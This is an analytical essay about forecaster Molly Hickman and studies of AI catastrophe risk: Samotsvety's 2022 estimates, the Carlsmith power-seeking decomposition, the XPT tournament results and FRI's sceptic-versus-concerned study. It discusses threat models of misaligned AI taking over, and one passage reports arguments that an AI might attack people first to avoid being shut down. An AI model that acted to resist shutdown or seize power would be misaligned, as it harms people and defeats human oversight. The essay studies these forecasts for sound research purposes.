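# Molly Hickman on forecasting AI risk with superforecasters and experts

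## Molly Hickman's career and her own forecasts of AI risk

Molly Hickman is a computer scientist and forecaster. She works in judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of future events when there is little past data or when the situation is so unusual that the past may be a poor guide. One such event is a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Hickman has made her own forecasts of this risk and has helped run studies of how other people forecast it.

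Hickman's personal web page, *Molly G Hickman*, lists a master's degree in computer science from Virginia Tech, test and evaluation work on crowdsourced intelligence projects at the MITRE Corporation, a US research non-profit, and work at nLine, a start-up that measures the reliability of electricity supplies. She then became a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where she and nine others wrote the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022. According to a short biography, the Federation of American Scientists' *Molly Hickman*, her work at FRI focused on ways to find the most impactful forecasting questions. By August 2024 she was a technical product manager at Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as she notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She also belongs to Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong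 records.

Her own forecasting record comes mostly from INFER, a platform that the US government uses, now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Such platforms use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A 90% forecast scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Some platforms add the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles both figures. A relative Brier score compares a forecaster with others who answered the same questions, so a negative number means better than the crowd. Samotsvety list Hickman as eighth in the 2020 season, with a relative score of −0.529, fourth in 2021, with −1.624, and among the top three of all time in January 2024.

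Molly Hickman's profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative platform shows her scores on twenty questions that closed between July 2021 and January 2024. She beat the crowd on fourteen. Her better scores include −0.231 on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and −0.291 on the failure of the United States to return to the Iran nuclear deal in 2021. Nearly all of these questions closed within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. Samotsvety similarly warns that its record as a whole rests mostly on geopolitics and technology questions that resolve within twelve months.

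### Terms and outcomes

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The label comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s, where the top 2% of participants earned it. A domain expert is someone whom researchers recruit for knowledge of a field such as AI or biosecurity, regardless of forecasting record. Some people belong to both groups. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI paper that Hickman co-wrote, makes the same distinction between "highly skilled generalist forecasters" and "AI domain experts".

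Hickman builds her ordinary forecasts from conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event given that another does or does not happen. In *forecasting the way i think about it*, Hickman (2024) describes sorting possible futures into a few types of world, estimating how likely each world is and how likely the bad outcome is within it, and combining the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calm world has a 70% chance and carries a 1% risk of disaster, while a turbulent world has a 30% chance and carries a 20% risk. The forecast is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%. Hickman thinks some people picture only the most likely world by default, which in this example would give a forecast of 1%.

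A conditional forecast, such as the risk of disaster if a government adopts some AI policy, is not a claim about what the policy would cause, because forecasters also consider what sort of world would adopt it. Perhaps people in that world are badly frightened, in which case the forecast may go up even though the policy helps. Hickman thinks that telling forecasters to hold everything else equal does not solve this, because a world in which only the policy changes will never come about, so nobody can score a forecast about it.

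Forecasts also have to be consistent with one another, which is easy to get wrong. In her 2024 defence of putting probabilities on AI risk, Hickman imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and moves to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and moves to 10.2%. Hickman is right that the size of each update shows how far that person expected the news, but the first person's figures are inconsistent. An event with a 1% chance can multiply a forecast by at most 100, and this forecast rises by a factor of 1,000. Hickman calls the change "a 10x update", which would make the new figure one in 100,000 and would be consistent with the 1% chance.

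Forecasts of AI risk also differ in what they predict. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe meant AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction meant AI causing the population to fall below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is extinction or some comparable permanent loss. A world where billions of people live on under the permanent control of machines could therefore be an existential catastrophe without being extinction. If AI caused a plague that killed a billion people and humanity then fully recovered, that would be a catastrophe in the XPT's sense but not an existential one. Deadlines also differ (2070 in some studies, 2100 or 2200 in others), and some questions assume that advanced AI arrives while others leave that open. Two people who give 38% and 1% may be answering different questions, in which case the gap between their figures doesn't measure how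 much they disagree.

### Expertise and the Xi Jinping forecast

In *How Not To Predict The Future*, a March 2024 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Hickman writes that forecasters can go wrong by trusting what they already believe or by trusting a clever model.

Hickman's argument about belief starts with Philip Tetlock, who in 1984 began asking officials, journalists and academics for numerical predictions in their own areas and published the results in 2005. She summarizes the findings as "Experts make for terrible forecasters", but weakens this claim considerably in a footnote. Tetlock's early study found that experts had a poor record overall, but it did not compare them directly with the kind of people who later became superforecasters. Other studies have found that superforecasters' pooled predictions beat those of intelligence analysts, though researchers still disagree about whether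 the pooling method explains the difference.

Hickman proposes that detailed knowledge makes it harder to notice when events have undermined one's picture of the world. Her example is Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for years before joining the IARPA tournament. He finished in the top 2%, but he did badly on China questions and much better on Africa, where he had never worked. His China forecasts caught up only after what he called "some serious de-biasing work". This is only one case, though Hickman reports that many superforecasters with a specialism tell similar stories. She still thinks people need expertise to understand events, but that confidence in it misleads them more the further ahead they look.

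More recent evidence from AI points the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Although Todd scored forecasts of progress rather than catastrophe, forecasters in this fast-moving field seem to have erred more from knowing too little about the subject than from knowing it too well.

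Open-minded forecasters can also react too strongly to new evidence. In early 2023, Myanmar's junta posted new election rules and announced tests of voting machines, and the crowd on INFER raised its forecast of an election that year from 35% on 10 February to 58% on 6 March. No further signs of an election followed, and by December the forecast was roughly zero.

Hickman uses one of her own forecasts as an example of trusting a model too much. INFER had asked whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party on 31 December 2022. She considered that he could die, retire, lose power to a rival, or swap the title for that of chairman. She gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. In September 2022, this method gave a 72% chance that he would stay, while the crowd's forecast was 94%. Xi was still general secretary on that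 date.

Small probabilities can add up to an error this large. If Xi could leave office by six independent routes, each with a 1% chance, he would have a 94% chance of staying, which was the crowd's figure. With thirty-three such routes, he would have a 72% chance. The forecast therefore depends on how many routes the forecaster thinks of, and on whether a remote possibility should get 1% or 0.1%, which hardly anyone can judge. Hickman identifies both problems and adds that the routes were not independent, since Xi could not both retire and be deposed. Over the life of the question, her score was 0.062 worse than the crowd's, her second-worst result of the twenty on her RAND profile.

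### Samotsvety's forecasts of September 2022

That same month Samotsvety published forecasts of AI risk. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, collected answers from eleven forecasters, including himself and Hickman. For each question he removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. For forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of their odds, which converts back to a probability of 21%, while a plain average would give 28%. The method limits how much one very high forecast raises the result when the others are low.

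The group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before the relevant AI. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Misaligned AI pursues ends that its makers did not intend. On a separate question, from the FTX Foundation, the group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with answers from 4% to 98%. AGI is roughly AI that can substitute for human labour across the economy. The 38% figure is higher partly because it assumes that AGI arrives, and partly because it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, with or without a takeover.

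Ranges this wide suggest that 25% was more a compromise than a shared view. Lifland also worried about bias from the group's ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. Some members had come to Samotsvety through social ties to the movement, so he calculated separate figures for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining. They gave 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI, a little over half the full group's figures. These results rest on only five people's forecasts, or three if Lifland trimmed the extremes as he did for the full group. He published aggregates and ranges without names, so it is unclear what Hickman forecast or whether she was one of the five.

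Before making these forecasts, most of the forecasters had read or skimmed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on the subject, and they had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI.

All of this predates ChatGPT and is now out of date. Eight of the group's forecasters made new AI forecasts in January 2023, and Samotsvety published their dates for AGI but no new estimate of risk. Hickman is not among the people thanked. On average, the eight gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, whereas a few months earlier the group had given it a 32% chance by late 2042. By November 2026, Lifland had moved much further toward early dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it likely that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers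 will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

### Two decompositions

Hickman's own forecasts from the 2022 exercise appear in the Asterisk essay. She tried more than one decomposition, a method that splits a hard question into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. Two of the results differed by nearly a factor of ten.

Carlsmith's decomposition has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. By 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are powerful, that plan, and that understand their strategic situation. People have strong incentives to build them. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway. Some of the bad ones, once in use, seek power and do damage on a huge scale. Some of that power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity. And the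 disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Hickman gave these steps 80, 95, 80, 60, 55 and 80%:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.161

This method gave her an estimate of 16.1%. Carlsmith's own estimate had been 5%, which he later decided was too low. He had put a 65% chance on the relevant systems existing by 2070, so 5% overall implied about 92% confidence that things would turn out fine if they did exist. On reflection, he did not expect to feel that confident when facing a machine that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion.

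Jonathan Mann, another Samotsvety member, divided the question of AI doom into four parts, and Hickman estimated the probability of each. She gave 30.4% to AI having the motive to cause doom, 10% to it having the means, 60% to it having the opportunity, and 95% to all three coming together on one team. Her estimates multiply to a 1.7% chance of doom.

She presents the gap as a lesson about models, but her two sets of answers also contradict each other unless the decompositions used different deadlines or definitions of doom. AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe without the means to do so, so anyone who gives the catastrophe a 16.1% chance has to give the means at least 16.1%, and Hickman gave 10%. The way Mann's numbers are combined may explain some of the remaining gap. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional on one another, but the essay doesn't list Mann's that way,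 so multiplying them treats motive, means and opportunity as independent. If an AI with the means would nearly always have the motive and the opportunity too, the same figures would allow a total as high as 9.5%.

Lifland objected to Carlsmith's chain on different grounds. In the chain, disaster happens only if every step does, so preventing any one step is enough to avoid it. A model with many ways to fail and only a few ways to succeed would be as easy to build, and it might give a much higher probability. The objection is a good one if the chain is supposed to cover every existential catastrophe from AI, because the total leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. But Hickman's forecast about Xi used a model with many routes to one outcome, and it failed because such routes are so easy to invent. Long lists of sufficient causes tend to raise an estimate, just as long lists of necessary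 steps tend to lower it.

Hickman advises forecasters to build several models, average them with more weight on those that make more sense, and then follow their intuition. She does not publish the result of doing this for AI. A plain average of her two figures is 8.9%, while the geometric mean of odds, Samotsvety's method, gives about 5.5%, so the result depends on how the figures are averaged. She argues that practice makes a forecaster's intuitions more reliable, which is plausible for questions that resolve every few months. It is much less clear whether an intuition trained on semiconductor exports and elections carries over to the end of human control, and practice cannot provide feedback on that question.

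### The Good Judgment superforecasters

In September 2022, a second group of forecasters began working through Carlsmith's steps. They were 21 superforecasters from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's work, and ten of them counted as AI experts. They first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and where more superforecasters joined them. They made their final updates in May 2023. The table compares their median answers with Hickman's.

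| Step (each assumes those above it) | Hickman | Good Judgment, September 2022 | Good Judgment, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 80% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder than misalignment | 80% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 76.5% | 40% |
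| Overall | 16.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Hickman and the superforecasters nearly agree on the first two steps. She gives a 76% chance that the systems will be both feasible and worth building, and the final superforecaster medians multiply to 72%. They disagree mostly about whether people could stop and reverse a disaster that had already begun. At the fifth step, Hickman gives a 55% chance that AI systems already seeking power and doing enormous damage will go on to disempower humanity permanently, while the median superforecaster gives 5%. Replacing her 55% with 5% and keeping her other answers would lower her total from 16.1% to 1.5%. Their estimates also differ by a factor of 2.4 at the fourth step and a factor of 2 at the sixth.

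The superforecasters' median probabilities for each step in May 2023 multiply to 0.2%, not to their median total of 1.0%, because the median of the totals need not equal the product of the step medians. Some forecasters also gave totals that differed from the product of their own step probabilities. One AI expert's step probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but the expert put the overall risk at 15%. The expert may have chosen intuition over the model, as Hickman recommends, or may have made a mistake.

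The form of the question also affected this group's forecasts. In the final round, the superforecasters also estimated the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their median was 6%. This is their closest counterpart to Samotsvety's 38%, though the two questions define AGI differently and Samotsvety's covers more kinds of catastrophe. Much of the gap between the two groups remains even with this change of question.

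Hickman has suggested keeping track of who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, and trusting them less when they call the technology hype. By that test, the errors Todd found count against superforecasters as a class. But those errors mainly cast doubt on their judgment of how fast AI advances, and the Good Judgment group ended up with the same forecast as Hickman on whether such systems would be feasible by 2070. Hickman and the group disagree on the fifth step, and a record of predicting benchmarks and revenues has little bearing on that step.

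## The 2022 tournament: superforecasters and experts on AI catastrophe

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether superforecasters and domain experts would come to agree about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change if they argued for months with money at stake. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with FRI, reverses these two figures, but FRI's working paper lists 80 experts, and Hadshar's own results show 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.

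Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The rest specialised in biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it and to volunteer for a tournament about it, so the experts' forecasts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

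### Four stages and reciprocal scoring

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, FRI combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, participants read what another team had written before making their final forecasts. Each team wrote up the main arguments for its members' forecasts. FRI paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

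The second condition is part of a method called reciprocal scoring. Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For all dates after 2030, FRI therefore asked each participant to give their own forecast and to predict what the experts and the superforecasters would each say, and it scored the two predictions.

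The method works best when forecasters cannot confer with the people whose answers they are predicting. If they expect those people to think hard about the question, their best way to guess the answers is to think hard about it too. In an earlier randomised experiment, forecasters who had to predict a separate panel's answers were about as accurate as forecasters scored on outcomes. But participants in the XPT spent months reading one another's arguments, so they could also score well by learning what the others believed.

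This matters because the best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median forecast of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

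### The forecasts

Hadshar credits Hickman and Zachary Jacobs, a colleague at FRI, with the data analysis behind the AI results. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
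| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probabilities for 2100 were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. For 2030, they were 35 times as high for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but much less likely to kill nearly everyone (0.074% against 0.38%).

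Even if the experts expected AGI sooner, that accounts for only a little of the gap between their forecasts and the superforecasters'. After the tournament, FRI asked the participants for the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%, and still six times the superforecasters' figure. When FRI moved the deadline for extinction to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how long a disaster would take to unfold once AGI exists.

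In the teams' written arguments, sceptical participants doubted that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Worried participants answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, that it might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

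The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A person can think AI extinction is very unlikely and still think too few people work on preventing it. But when FRI asked superforecasters after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

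### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recalls in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that it had expected argument to bring forecasters closer together. However, its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Hickman and four co-authors offer an explanation in the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities methodically as evidence comes in. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the participants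 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

These findings are weak evidence for the explanation. An unbiased person who expects the danger to come from machines that do not exist yet would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating how much others agree is stronger evidence, but people who have reasoned well can make that mistake too. The explanation also needs to account for the superforecasters, who changed their forecasts as little as the experts did.

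The design of the tournament may have contributed. Participants did not have to be anonymous after the first stage, and people find it harder to abandon a position they have defended in public. Many participants also dropped out, and only 39 of the 80 experts finished all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. Some who stayed said they had engaged too little with the other side's arguments, and FRI tested this complaint in a follow-up study.

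The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the working paper. It later asked Anthropic's model Claude to compare the evaluators' criticisms with the changes in the journal version. According to the result, *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators criticised the study for not dealing adequately with participants who dropped out, not capturing the uncertainty properly in its confidence intervals, and not measuring how far the forecasts depended on one another. They also asked whether participants had anchored on earlier forecasts that FRI showed them.

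FRI calculated a confidence interval around each median forecast, which indicates how far the median might have moved if FRI had recruited other people of the same kind. The interval can therefore be narrow even if every participant regards the forecast as little better than a guess. If teammates influenced one another, the interval is probably too narrow even as a measure of that movement, because 88 people who have talked for months provide less information than 88 who have not.

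Anchoring could matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking for extinction risks as odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. The effect is probably smaller among people who are used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test that.

The authors did not respond in writing to The Unjournal. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version adds replication data and a discussion of anonymity, in which the authors say their choice "may have been a mistake". It adds no analysis of the dropouts and does not change the statistical methods.

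### The first questions to resolve

The XPT also included short-run questions, partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

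| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields as well as better knowledge.

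Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. FRI notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions favor both rules.

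FRI also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so good short-run forecasters were about as worried as bad ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most forecasters, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher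 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. Their errors on the benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe are also wrong, because a forecaster who underestimated what AI can do may still be right about how slowly it changes the world outside the laboratory.

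### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but think governments should ignore its numbers. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability, and argue that none of them works for AI existential risk.

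No past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine, so forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as car insurers do. They also have no theory of AI comparable to astronomers' knowledge of how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls as size increases, which lets astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids that nobody has ever seen strike. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants' written reasons contained plenty of speculation and hardly any quantitative models.

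Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't be used to judge whether to trust their personal judgment about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so hugely overstates one-in-a-million risks. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

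Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. With shared questions and Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Their claim that such overestimation is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong in principle, but it still holds for AI in practice, since the XPT has 38 resolved questions and skill at forecasting other rare events might not transfer to AI.

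They also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say anyone who must use the XPT's numbers should use the superforecasters' lower ones, since past research found that domain experts forecast worse. The 2025 results undercut that advice, because experts matched superforecasters overall and did better on AI.

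### Hickman's reply

Hickman answered in August 2024 with three arguments for putting probabilities on AI risk. The first is that numbers make disagreements clear. People understand words such as "unlikely" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is "negligible", but they don't say how small that is. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Her question is fair, because their claim is itself a forecast, and it has no better reference class or theory behind it than the forecasts they reject.

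Her second argument is that people can reason usefully about events without close precedents. Her example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing contradictory opinions. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. Wars have many precedents, and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they had been right. Hickman is more persuasive when she argues that much of the value lies in identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of extinction forecasts matters less. The two sides are close on this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict AI milestones and economic effects.

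In Hickman's cyberattack example, the worried person's figures are consistent and imply a drop from 10% to 9.2% if no attack comes. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance of happening cannot raise a forecast a thousandfold. The error helps Hickman's case in one respect, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only promised to become "more concerned". It also shows how easily even a skilled forecaster can lose track of very small probabilities, which are the subject of the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor.

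Her third argument is that people can be held to account for numerical forecasts, so she would put less trust in those whom AI progress keeps surprising. FRI found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, which seems to count against using such records to judge forecasts of catastrophe. But FRI measured accuracy on questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and Hickman's test concerns AI alone. The group that was less surprised by the four AI results was also more worried, but the two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism and in much else. A better test would compare superforecasters with one another, to see whether those who foresaw the AI results also gave higher forecasts of AI catastrophe, and then compare the experts in the same way.

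## The 2023 debate between people concerned and sceptical about AI risk

Neither side in the XPT persuaded the other, possibly because they never properly engaged with each other's arguments. In a March 2023 post-mortem, Damien Laird noted that comments and chat messages had dwindled as the tournament went on. After FRI released the results that July, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain his view that people were underrating AI.

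FRI had already run a follow-up study that tested much the same complaint before Alexander and McCluskey wrote their posts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Hickman is one of the report's seven authors, and FRI published it in March 2024.

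### Participants and method

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search that drew on the effective altruism community.

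Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI moderated about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

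The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stays below a million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion. A world where machines permanently rule over billions of people would therefore count only if its economy had also collapsed.

### How far the forecasts moved

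| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group's view. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited the political response to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of it, and the sixth gave no reason.

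FRI picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how far AI researchers and forecasters disagree in general. The selection also made persuasion less likely, because FRI chose the sceptics for their low forecasts in the XPT, where months of argument had probably failed to change their minds.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics reported that concerned participants see rapid progress, no solution to the alignment problem, and strong incentives for developers to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main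 cause of the disagreement.

The summaries did not match completely. Some concerned participants argued that survival would require many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this argument is missing from the sceptics' version. The omission is important because the argument turns the sceptics' own leading argument around. FRI also judged the summaries itself. In a stricter test, outsiders would have tried to tell a sceptic's statement of the sceptical case from a concerned participant's imitation.

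The study is better evidence against Alexander's complaint than against the opposite one, that worried experts spend too little time with thoughtful sceptics. The sceptics did extra reading, heard from experts and put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, yet they barely changed their views. The concerned group had no equivalent exposure to sceptical arguments. Three of its members said they were dissatisfied with the other group, compared with one sceptic.

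### Short-term expectations

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To find out, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI then calculated what their forecast of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

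Some popular topics hardly affected forecasts of catastrophe. The median participant on either side would not change their forecast based on whether US economic growth averages 4% a year or whether the US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed. AI solving novel mathematical problems would also have little effect. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it happened. The median sceptic gave it a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so both groups seem to have underestimated that chance.

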